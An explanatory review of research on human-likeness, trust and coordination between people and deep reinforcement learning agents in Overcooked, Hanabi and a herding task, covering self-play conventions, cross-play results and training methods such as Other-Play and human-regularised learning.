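# Human-likeness and trust in deep reinforcement learning agents that work with people

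## What do human-likeness and trust mean for a learned agent?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a computer program to choose actions by trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds. Its most famous results came in games such as Go and StarCraft, where the program plays against people. In other research, the program works with a person. They might cook together in a video game, play a cooperative card game, or share a physical task, with the program controlling a robot. Researchers want to know what makes a person trust such a partner and want to keep working with it. A common suggestion is that the program should behave more like a human. But "human-like" and "trust" each have several meanings, and a result about one meaning may not hold for another.

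### Learning to cook with someone

An *agent* is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action on its own. Much of the research uses agents that cook in a simulated kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) turned the commercial video game Overcooked into a simple test in which a person controls one chef and an agent controls the other in a small grid kitchen. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry the dish to the serving area. Each soup earns both of them the same 20 points, whoever did the work. At each timestep a chef has six options: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up an onion or set down a dish.

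This would be easy for one cook with time to spare, but coordinating with a second cook makes it harder. In the Cramped Room layout, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it, but only if the other cook picks them up on the far side.

The rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation is its *policy*. In mathematical notation a policy π gives a probability π(a | τ) to every action a, where τ stands for everything the agent has observed and done so far. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network, which is in effect a very large adjustable formula, computes these probabilities. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected total reward,

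J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive timesteps, E means the average over many games, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less.

An untrained network moves its chef more or less at random. The chef occasionally puts an onion in a pot and eventually delivers a soup, and the training algorithm makes the choices that led to the soup more likely. This takes a lot of practice. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained their cooking agent for three billion timesteps, then had 73 people play with it in games of 200 timesteps. J counts only soups. Whether the agent's movements make sense to a human affects J only if the training partner reacts as a human would. In self-play, the most common set-up, that partner is a copy of the agent.

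Some agents get their policies in other ways. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network to output the action that a human took in each recorded situation. A *rule-based agent* follows a policy that a programmer wrote by hand.

### A card game about reading intentions

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) note in *OvercookedV2* that research on cooperation between people and AI has relied mainly on two games, Overcooked and Hanabi. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, and most of the difficulty lies in working out what the other players mean.

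In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outward, so she sees her partner's cards but not her own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for every card on a stack, so a perfect score is 25. On her turn, a player may play a card, discard a card or give a hint. If she plays a card that doesn't come next in its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, she names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in her partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team recovers a token when someone discards or when a stack reaches its 5. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the deck has run out and each player has had one last turn, or when the team loses its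 third life, in which case the published rules give it a score of zero.

The rules of Hanabi keep hints scarce. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated that a team can give at most 29 in a game: eight from the starting tokens, four from completed stacks and 17 from discards. That is too few to specify the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play, so people infer more from a hint than it literally says. Suppose a player's partner identifies one of her cards as red and tells her nothing else. She doesn't know its rank, but she plays it because the hint would be wasted unless the card could be played now. Experienced players develop such inferences into *conventions*, agreed ways of coordinating that work only if both partners follow them. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected games from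 a website whose players share a large family of these conventions. The 1,858 two-player games they released averaged 23.37 points out of 25.

### Four things that "human-like" can mean

In the plainest sense, an agent is human-like if it does what people do in the same situations. Researchers can check this *behavioural human-likeness* without asking anyone's opinion. Dizdarević and colleagues give an agent the record of a human Hanabi game up to some move and look at the probability that its policy assigns to the move the human made. They average the negative logarithm of that probability over many moves to get a score, and a lower score means a closer match. They caution that an agent can play well with humans without predicting human moves accurately.

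*Perceived human-likeness* is the partner's judgement. Zhang and colleagues asked their players how far they agreed that "The agent's actions were human-like". A player judges from one short game, without statistics about what other people do in the same kitchen, so her rating may not track the first quantity.

People also call an agent human-like when its makers built it from human data or human conventions. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) lists a range of Hanabi agents, including two that differ in this way. SmartBot is a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. Off-Belief Learning is a reinforcement learning method that starts from the literal information in the game and uses no conventions.

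Finally, a player may believe that her partner *is* human. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, an earlier study by Siu, Peña and colleagues, mentions an experiment with a rule-based agent called Implicature AI. The only significant survey result was that people were more likely to mistake it for another human. An experimenter can change this belief without changing the policy, by telling participants something different about who their partner is.

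An agent trained entirely on human play can still behave in ways that people usually don't. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked, about 16 games per layout, and trained networks to copy them. The resulting agents sometimes got stuck repeating one action indefinitely, such as walking into each other, which two people would not usually do. The researchers had to add a rule that broke the deadlock with a random move. A partner's impression of the agent is a separate matter from both its training and its behavior. Someone who saw only the smooth stretches might well rate the agent as human-like while knowing that it was a program.

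### Trust, and what people do with it

*Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. "Agent" here means a person or a machine. The Hanabi player with the red card faces both conditions, because she does not know the card's rank and her team loses a life if she has misread the hint.

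Her trust is the expectation that the hint was a good one. Playing the card is *reliance*, which is a behaviour. Lee and See place the two on a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, with other factors intervening along the way. An operator may trust an automatic system but lack the time to switch it on. In Hanabi, a player may trust her partner but hold the card back because the team is down to its last life. She may also play the card without trusting her partner, because it is the final turn and there is little left to lose.

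Experiments also show a gap between the trust people report and how they behave. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite work in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a matching change in their behaviour. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, describe a study by Kulms and Kopp in which participants reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. That experiment varied the adviser's appearance and not how it played, but it is a good reason to check whether a finding about trust is based on what people said or what they did.

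Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, instead describe trust in an agent as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable and act on its advice, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. They also stress that trust changes over time. It forms, an error damages it, and an apology or explanation may partly repair it. A rating taken after one game measures trust at only one moment in this process.

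More trust is not always better. Lee and See use the term *calibration* for the match between how much people trust a system and what it can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads people to reject systems that would have helped them.

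Trusting a partner, liking it and wanting to play with it again are different things. A player might enjoy an erratic partner, or trust a competent one but find the games dull. The 2021 Hanabi survey by Siu and colleagues had separate items for trust, comfort, reliability and which agent the player preferred. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, also treats behavioural trust, subjective trust and willingness to interact again as separate outcomes.

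### Predictable and legible

Explanations of trust often include two further properties, predictability and legibility, which both come from research on how robots move. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish them by what the observer infers. Behaviour is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the agent's goal would expect. It is *legible* if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

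Predictability and legibility can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together, the predictable motion goes efficiently straight to the cup, but for much of the way it looks the same as a reach for the left-hand cup. The legible motion swings further to the right than it needs to, which shows early on which cup the arm is reaching for. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, generate predictable motion by minimising ½∫ξ′(t)² dt, where ξ is the arm's path and ξ′ its velocity. They generate legible motion by maximising the probability that an observer assigns to the correct goal as the motion unfolds, with extra weight on the beginning.

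They then had 18 people prepare tea orders with the robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup and the participant gathered the ingredients for that colour, so knowing early which cup was coming helped. Teamwork was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion, and both did better than motion that merely reached the cup without hitting anything. Surprisingly, participants also rated the legible motion as more predictable. In hindsight, the motion that was easiest to work with seemed to them to be what they had expected. The effect disappeared in a follow-up where nobody needed to guess the robot's goal. Questionnaire answers about predictability may therefore partly reflect how well the work went.

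The same distinction applies to Hanabi, where a partner is predictable if she always plays a card she knows to be playable, and legible if her hints have an obvious purpose.

### Why human-likeness might help, and why it might not

One argument for human-like behaviour is that it makes an agent easier for people to anticipate. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, draw on joint activity theory, which holds that good teams have common ground, can redirect one another as conditions change, and have *interpredictability*, the ability to anticipate each other's actions accurately. People have practised anticipating other people all their lives, and an agent that cooks or hints as people do would let a new partner use that practice from the start.

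Agents that do not act like people can be baffling partners. Gessler and colleagues report that when a human player leaves plates on several counters, trained Overcooked agents may stand still in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although they have all the skills needed for the next soup. It is hard to plan around a partner like that. In supporting evidence from robotics, Dragan (2015) found in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that predictable and legible motion raised ratings of trust and comfort.

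This argument is plausible, but it has a gap. On this account, being able to read the agent helps the partner, and human-likeness is only one way to make that possible. The formula behind the robot's predictable reach, for example, contains nothing about human arms. It rewards efficiency, which people expect of anything that seems to have a goal.

However, an agent that copies people may copy their mistakes and add some of its own. On the two hardest kitchen layouts, Carroll and colleagues' behavior-cloned agents scored well below the average human when playing with each other. Human-likeness can also raise expectations that the agent fails to meet. A Hanabi player who sees an agent use one familiar convention may assume that it knows the rest, and lose a life because it does not. Alipour and colleagues discuss this kind of mismatch as a cause of lost trust.

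Their main subject is the *uncanny valley*, an idea the roboticist Masahiro Mori put forward in 1970. He proposed that people warm to machines as they become more human-like, until a point just short of full likeness where the machine suddenly seems eerie. The results across 53 studies were mixed. Many reported that eeriness lowers trust, while others found no significant effect. Most of the studies used still images or hypothetical scenarios and involved little real-time interaction. It is doubtful how much of this applies to a partner that has no face and that people know only through actions such as handling onions or giving hints.

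Human-like design could also lead people to trust an agent too much. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), a study of people writing with an artificial agent, links human-like design to trust and a sense of partnership, and raises the concern that this trust may exceed what the agent's suggestions deserve. Lee and See would call this overtrust.

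## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people?

Self-play has taken programs past human experts in competitive games such as Go. In cooperative games such as Overcooked and Hanabi, however, it often produces an agent that scores very well with its copies and badly with everyone else. Carroll and colleagues explain the contrast with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply, which guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human blunders. In the cooperative one, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 to both players, but the human makes a poor move and they end up with 1, the lowest possible score. The human's mistakes can only help the agent when they are opponents, but they hurt it when the two are partners, and so can a sensible move that the agent never met in training.

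### How a private convention forms

Suppose one network plays both seats in Hanabi. At first its hints and plays are close to random. In an early game, one player happens to give a red hint just before the other plays its newest card, and the card fits. The training algorithm then makes two choices slightly more likely: giving a red hint when the partner's newest card is playable, and playing the newest card after a red hint. As each choice becomes more common, the other leads to a point more often. After enough games the habit is fixed, and a red hint means "play your newest card", whatever colour that card is.

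A second training run, starting from different random numbers, might settle on yellow instead. The expected reward J is the same for either colour, because swapping two colours throughout the game changes neither the rules nor the scores. Researchers call such a swap a *symmetry*. A convention that treats red differently from yellow breaks the symmetry. Copies always break it in the same way because they are the same network, but a stranger has no reason to do so.

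Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the card game Hanabi that learned to use "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues found one agent whose colour hints meant that its partner could probably discard the fourth card, while another agent, trained by the same method, used different colours to point to different cards to play.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a one-move game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they score 1.0 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. The levers have no labels, so the nine can't be told apart.

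In self-play, an agent that settles on any of the nine levers worth 1.0 always matches its copy and gets the maximum score. It has no reason to settle on the tenth lever, which is worth only 0.9. But if two agents from separate training runs each settle on one of the nine, they have a one in nine chance of choosing the same lever, so their expected score is 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11.

Now suppose that both players pull the tenth lever with probability p and otherwise choose at random among the nine. They meet at the tenth lever with probability p², and at one of the others with probability (1 − p)²/9. Their expected score is

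0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This comes to 0.11 when p is 0, 0.25 when p is ½, and 0.9 when p is 1. The tenth lever is the safe choice because it is the only one two strangers can both single out. But it is safe only if the stranger reasons the same way, so a player who pulls it alongside a self-play agent gets nothing.

Failing to coordinate can also lose points. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) uses a game with two risky actions and one safe one. Two players who choose the same risky action get 2, and two who choose different risky actions lose 2. If either plays safe, they get 1. Agents trained through self-play always learn one of the risky actions. In a large population of such agents, the average score with a partner they didn't train with is 0, while playing safe would have scored 1.

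Outside the lever game, people rarely have to choose among unlabeled options. Hu and colleagues point to research on *focal points*, choices that stand out because of shared background knowledge. Two friends who get separated in New York can guess where to meet because they both know the city. The lever game deliberately leaves out such knowledge, and a self-play agent lacks it too. One of the better reasons to want human conventions in an agent is that it could use them to predict which of many equally good options a person is likely to choose.

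### Hanabi scores with copies, other agents and people

*Cross-play* tests an agent with partners it did not meet in training. For two agents A and B, researchers usually average the score J over both seating orders, ½[J(A, B) + J(B, A)], and compare the result with the self-play scores. In 2021, Siu and colleagues collected the two-player Hanabi scores reported in earlier papers. Some of these scores appear below.

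| Agent | With itself | With other agents | With people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACHA (learned) | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (rule-based) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

SAD, the Simplified Action Decoder, was a leading self-play method for the card game Hanabi in 2019. It scored within a point of the perfect 25 when paired with a copy of itself, but very few points when paired with an agent from another run of the same method. SAD+AUX adds a side task in which the network also predicts whether each of the agent's cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. This pushes the agent to base its moves on what the cards are. Agents from different runs then play much better together, but people still did badly with SAD+AUX.

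Siu and colleagues warn that the papers used different test conditions, such as the number of games or the pool of partners. Even the SAD scores, which come from Hu and colleagues, need some care. The cross-play scores of 3.0 and 21.1 leave out the worst of twelve trained models, and over all pairs they are 2.5 and 17.7. The human score comes from a different, previously published model that Hu and colleagues had picked for its high cross-play score.

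That score also comes from only 20 people, members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the self-play bot and one with a bot trained by Other-Play, a remedy based on the logic of the lever game. With the self-play bot, 17 of the 20 games ended because the team had lost all three lives. Hu and colleagues let those teams keep their points, but the published rules would have given them zero. The players' inexperience can't explain all of this, since the same people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot.

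Intentional AI, in the last row of the table, is a hand-written agent designed for human partners. It scored about half as much in self-play as the learned agents did, but people did far better with it than with SAD+AUX. The conditions again differed, but a self-play score is evidently a poor guide to how well an agent plays with a person.

Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*, trained eleven Hanabi agents with identical settings and counted how often each pair would choose different actions in the same situations. The more often a pair's choices differed, the worse the two played together, with a correlation of −0.978. One agent scored 19.58 with itself but failed with all ten others, and this outlier may account for much of the correlation. None of the eleven averaged more than 7.29 points with any of six rule-based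 agents.

Self-play doesn't always produce agents that fail with new partners. Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi by rewarding the network much more strongly for keeping its choices random during training. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) also describes a self-play agent that scores as well with agents from other training runs as with itself. But *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that self-play agents trained with extra randomness still had very low cross-play scores in two Overcooked layouts, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

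Cross-play between training runs is also a fairly easy test, because all the runs use the same code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this matters by pairing agents from eleven implementations of Other-Play in a game called Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another. These scores suggest that testing agents with partners trained on the same code is reasonable, at least for one method in one game. They don't show whether agents that play well with each other also play well with people, and the SAD+AUX scores suggest that they may not.

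### An agent trained with a model of a person

Carroll and colleagues tested the problem in Overcooked with human players. Besides Cramped Room and Counter Circuit, they built three layouts. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup. In Coordination Ring, both cooks move around a loop and must avoid meeting head-on. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can complete a soup alone, so one must pass ingredients to the other.

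The study compared three main kinds of agent. One learned through self-play, another learned in a population of three agents that trained with each other, and the third trained with a behaviour-cloned model of a human as its partner. The human data affected only that partner, and the third agent was still rewarded for soup rather than for copying people. In most layouts its training began with self-play and shifted gradually to the human model, because agents that started with a competent partner tended to learn to let the partner do the cooking.

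The researchers set aside half of their human recordings to build a second model, a *human proxy*, for testing. The self-play and population agents scored far lower with this proxy than with agents like themselves. The agent trained with the cloned partner did much better. A network that only copied people tended to score in between.

Then 60 people, recruited online, each played all five layouts with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the cloned partner scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues plot the average scores without listing them, but report that the agent's overall advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01).

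The researchers got that result after discarding 41 games, some because the person did nothing or the game stopped early, and many because the person was mostly testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). The gap was also smaller than in simulation. The researchers guess that people worked out how to get a decent performance from an awkward partner, which the proxy couldn't do.

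### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

The cloned partner may have helped because the agent learned from it what people do. Or it may have helped just because it was erratic enough to put the agent in a wider range of situations, in which case its resemblance to a person didn't matter. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation was unlikely, partly because planning programs, which can compute a move in any situation, also did badly with the human proxy.

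Gessler and colleagues later found good evidence for it. They had ten separately trained Overcooked agents play with each other, saved every tenth moment of those games, and used these moments as starting points for further self-play. Each agent still trained only with its own copies, so the agents could not develop shared conventions with each other. Average cross-play scores nevertheless rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination, where the self-play score was about 200. In Coordination Ring they rose from 96 to 198, but were still well below the self-play score. In Cramped Room there had been almost no gap to begin with.

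Much of the trouble in Overcooked, at least when agents play with other agents, seems to come from unfamiliar situations. Self-play rewards a network for finding one good routine and repeating it. The copies rarely leave that routine, so training does little to shape what the network does in other situations. That would explain why a few stray plates can leave an agent stuck.

Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens where conventions do matter, because only one cook can see which recipe to make. In the simplest kitchen, self-play agents earned 154 points with their copies and −55 with agents from other training runs, since wrong dishes lost points. Training from a wider range of starting states raised the score with those other agents only to −17. The agents had learned to signal the recipe with arbitrary gestures, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Partners from other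 runs misread the signal and either stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish.

Good results in the original Overcooked are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned human conventions, because it may only have become better at handling unexpected behavior from its partner.

### What goes wrong during play

Blocking is the easiest failure to see. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents usually expected traffic to move in one direction around the ring during a given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, an agent carrying soup always went right and then down, even if a person was standing in the right-hand corner and going down first would have avoided her. People learned to stay out of the corner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) measures this kind of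 failure by counting collisions between human and agent per delivered soup, in games with 40 participants.

Sometimes an agent waits for a move that its human partner never makes. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, although there were two. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for her to deliver soup from the top one.

In Hanabi, the typical failure is that a partner misreads a hint. Hu and colleagues describe a SAD agent that hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. A partner from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

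An agent can also ignore what its partner is trying to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both tomatoes and onions. The person fetches only tomatoes, clearly planning a tomato soup, but the agent adds onions to the pot. The mixed soup matches no order and earns no reward. The agent had trained with a population of self-play partners, but they all played for the highest reward, and none had a human's arbitrary preference for tomatoes.

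### Tests for rare situations

Examples like these don't show how common the failures are, and an average score can miss rare ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) borrows a method from software engineering, the *unit test*, which checks a program's response to one specific case. The tests put an agent in Overcooked situations where the right response is obvious to a person and measure how often the agent responds that way.

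Some tests put the kitchen in an odd state, such as with a finished soup on a counter or the agent holding an object it has no use for. Others give the agent an awkward partner, such as one who blocks the onion dispenser or needs the agent to step out of the way. In the hardest group, the partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent has to notice this over time and take over the partner's work.

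No deep reinforcement learning agent scored above 65% on the tests, although these agents had trained with models of people, not just copies of themselves. A hand-written planning agent passed 86% of the odd-state tests and 95% of the awkward-partner tests. It also passed 75% of the tests that require memory, even though it kept almost no record of the past. The same team wrote the planner and the tests, which may have favored the planner, but its results still show that a program could pass most of the tests.

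When Knott and colleagues used situations from recorded human play as starting points for training games, the agents passed more robustness tests, but their average score with a varied set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell. Someone choosing an agent by its average score could therefore pick the one more likely to freeze when its partner pauses to think. The researchers had first tried to measure robustness with human partners, but people varied so much that this would have required a huge number of participants.

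### Can a good team score hide an agent working alone?

A team can succeed without cooperating when one player could do the task alone. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how much the players in an Overcooked team depended on each other. They looked for pairs of actions in which one player's action makes the other's possible, as when one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. They called the exchange *constructive* if the object ended up in a delivered soup and the players weren't just handing it back and forth.

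Researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with four agents designed for unfamiliar partners. In Forced Coordination, where teamwork is unavoidable, teams with more constructive exchanges scored higher, with a correlation of 0.81. In Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone, the correlation was only 0.19. COLE had the best average score there, 76 points with people, but took part in fewer than two constructive exchanges per game. In Forced Coordination, it took part in more than eleven per game but scored only 57 points.

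People tried to involve the agents, but in Counter Circuit the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the exchanges that people started, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. These percentages may be too high, because any onion left on a counter can count as an offer, even if the person simply put it down. A scripted partner that only passed onions gives a cleaner test. The agents failed to take up at least 75% of its offers, and two of them ignored every one.

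Working separately may be sensible if, for example, two cooks can each make soup without getting in the other's way. But we can't tell from the team score whether that happened or whether a person kept offering help and finally gave up. Biswas and colleagues suggest that unanswered offers damage trust, although they measured actions and scores rather than trust itself.

A capable agent can also make it hard to see changes in the person's play from the team's score. In the Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the agent could do most of the work alone, and the team's score stayed roughly level from game to game, while pairs of humans improved. People playing with the agent changed how they played and delivered a growing share of the dishes themselves, but this made no visible difference to the score.

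## Which training methods prepare an agent for human partners, and do they make it more human-like?

Researchers prepare agents for new situations and for partners with unfamiliar conventions in two broad ways. One is to include human behaviour in the training, as recordings or as a model of how people act. The other is to train without human behaviour, in a way that makes the agent rely less on any particular partner. Only the first is meant to make the agent or its practice partners human-like, but much of the recent progress in Overcooked has come from the second.

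### Rewarding an agent for staying close to human play

A cloned policy copies people along with their mistakes, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps whatever earns reward, however odd it looks to a partner. *Human-regularised learning* is a compromise. Researchers first clone a policy π_human from recordings, then look for a new policy π that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ·D(π ‖ π_human).

Q(a) is the expected total reward after action a, so the first term is the policy's expected value. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_human(a)]. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π favours actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets how heavily the agent is penalised for acting unlike a human.

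For a single decision with fixed values, the solution is simple. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so Q(a) − λ ln[π(a)/π_human(a)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ π_human(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ),

where ∝ means that we work out the right-hand side for each action and then divide by the sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

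As a made-up example, suppose people in the Counter Circuit kitchen carry an onion around the counter 80% of the time and pass it across 20% of the time. Carrying is worth 1.0 and passing 1.5. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × e^1.0 ≈ 2.17 and 0.2 × e^1.5 ≈ 0.90, so the agent carries the onion about 71% of the time, which is still close to the human habit. With λ = 0.1, the exponents become 10 and 15, and the agent passes the onion 97% of the time. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.36.

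The same human data can therefore produce an agent that acts much as people do or one that hardly ever does. The term "human-regularised" describes how an agent was trained. How closely it behaves like a person depends on λ and on how much reward it would lose by following the human habit.

The formula is most attractive for conventions. If two actions are equally valuable, the exponentials cancel and the agent chooses between them in exactly the same ratio as people do. This matters because reward alone gives no basis for choosing between equally good conventions. When actions differ in value, the agent can still improve on what people do.

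This method also has weaknesses. If the clone gives an action zero probability, the agent will never choose it, however valuable it is. Most clones give every action at least a small probability, but their predictions are unreliable in situations missing from the recordings. The Q values also depend on what the partner will do next, so researchers still need a real or simulated partner to calculate them.

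Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied the penalty to programs that plan ahead in chess and Go. The programs played better than pure clones and predicted human moves more accurately. This is good evidence that strength and behavioural human-likeness can rise together, although the players in these games are opponents rather than partners. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the penalty in all three steps of their method for Hanabi, described in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They built a better model of human players, trained a partner for that model, and had this partner plan ahead during play, with a penalty for straying from its trained policy. When paired with a varied group of human strangers, the agent scored higher than expert human players did.

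### Building human movement into an agent

For most everyday tasks, nobody has a large set of recordings, so researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney start from compact equations for how people move, which they can fit to data from as few as five to ten people or teams. In their herding test task, two players each steer a herder around a field to drive animals into a marked area and keep them there. The animals wander at random and flee from any herder that comes close.

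Patil, Nalepka and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Perceptual-Motor Primitives for Better Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a herder's distance r from the centre of the field by the equation

r̈ + αṙ + ω²(r − r_T − r_min) = 0.

This is the equation of a damped spring. The spring pulls the herder to a point slightly further out than the animal it is chasing, so that the animal flees inwards. The animal is at distance r_T, the margin is r_min, ṙ and r̈ are the herder's velocity and acceleration, and α and ω control how the motion settles. A similar equation handles the herder's angle. Under a separate rule, also based on human play, the herder chases the animal furthest from the marked area among those nearer to this herder than to the other.

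The hybrid agents use a neural network for one of these two jobs. In the first version, the network picks the animal and the equations move the herder. In the second, the human rule picks the animal and the network moves the herder. Patil and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials of each version, in which two identical herders had to hold four animals in place for ten seconds. The first version succeeded in every trial and the second in 98%.

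The equations and the human rule without any network reached only 27%. That comparison is a little unfair to the human model, because the researchers had simplified it by leaving out a technique that expert pairs use to hold a herd together, in which both players swing back and forth to encircle it together.

The human parts clearly made the task easier to learn. The hybrids needed 10 million and 25 million training steps, while networks learning both jobs still failed after more than 100 million. It is less clear whether the finished agents behaved like people. They took about as long as expert human pairs to finish a trial, but spent far less time on the encircling movement. The network that picked animals also succeeded partly because it abandoned the human rule once the animals were inside the area.

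These trials involved no human players. In a 2023 follow-up, *Scaffolding Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents using Dynamical Perceptual-Motor Primitives*, hybrids paired with simulated novices and experts again got better results than pure deep reinforcement learning agents. bin Kamruddin (2025) also combined herding models with deep reinforcement learning to build agents for human partners.

The studies with real people mostly compare deep reinforcement learning agents with the human-based models themselves. In *A comparison of dynamical perceptual-motor primitives and deep reinforcement learning*, Rigoli, Patil and colleagues (2022) used both kinds of agent to teach novices to herd. Novices learned as much from agents whose movements followed equations modelled on human movement as from expert human trainers, and they preferred these agents to the deep reinforcement learning agents. In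 *Action decision congruence between human and deep reinforcement learning agents*, Patil, Bagala and colleagues (2023) found that people performed significantly worse with a self-play agent than with one that chose its actions by a rule modelled on human performance. People's choices also agreed less often with what the self-play agent would have recommended.

These results favour human-based agents only over deep reinforcement learning agents that had no special preparation for human partners. They also don't show how people feel about the hybrids. In the doctoral thesis *Assessing human-like artificial-agents from dynamical models of human perceptual-motor behaviour*, which brings together several of the herding papers, Rigoli (2021) concludes that people prefer hybrids to deep reinforcement learning agents. However, the preference study it describes compared two agents based on the movement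 equations with one deep reinforcement learning agent.

### Taking the arbitrary choices out of self-play

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues illustrated with the lever game, uses no human data. It keeps self-play but relabels the game for one of the two copies. The agent maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π, φ(π))],

where φ is a symmetry of the game picked at random and φ(π) is the same policy playing under the new labels. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. One player's red may be the other player's blue.

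Other-Play removes only the arbitrary choices that researchers can write down as symmetries in advance, and nothing in its objective favours the conventions that people use. For example, a private convention might be that a red hint means "play your newest card". Under a random relabelling of the colours, red stays red only one time in five, so this convention usually fails and disappears during training. A convention that treats all colours alike, such as playing the newest card after any colour hint, can survive. In a kitchen, it is just as arbitrary whether the cooks go clockwise or anticlockwise, but the pots and dispensers usually stand where a mirror image would change the task, so Other-Play has little to relabel.

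*Off-belief learning*, introduced by Hu, Lerer and colleagues in a 2021 paper of that name, goes further by training an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. Suppose a player learns from a hint at the start of a Hanabi game that one of her cards is red, and she sees no red cards in her partner's hand. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, the only rank she could play now, so if her partner gives hints at random, the chance that her card is a 1 is 3 in 10. An experienced human would assume the hint had a purpose and play the card, but an off-belief agent would normally wait for a hint about the card's rank.

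Researchers can then repeat the training with a second agent, which assumes that past moves came from the first. Because the first agent gives hints for a reason, the second can infer more from its moves. Separate runs end up with compatible policies because they all build their inferences from the same starting point.

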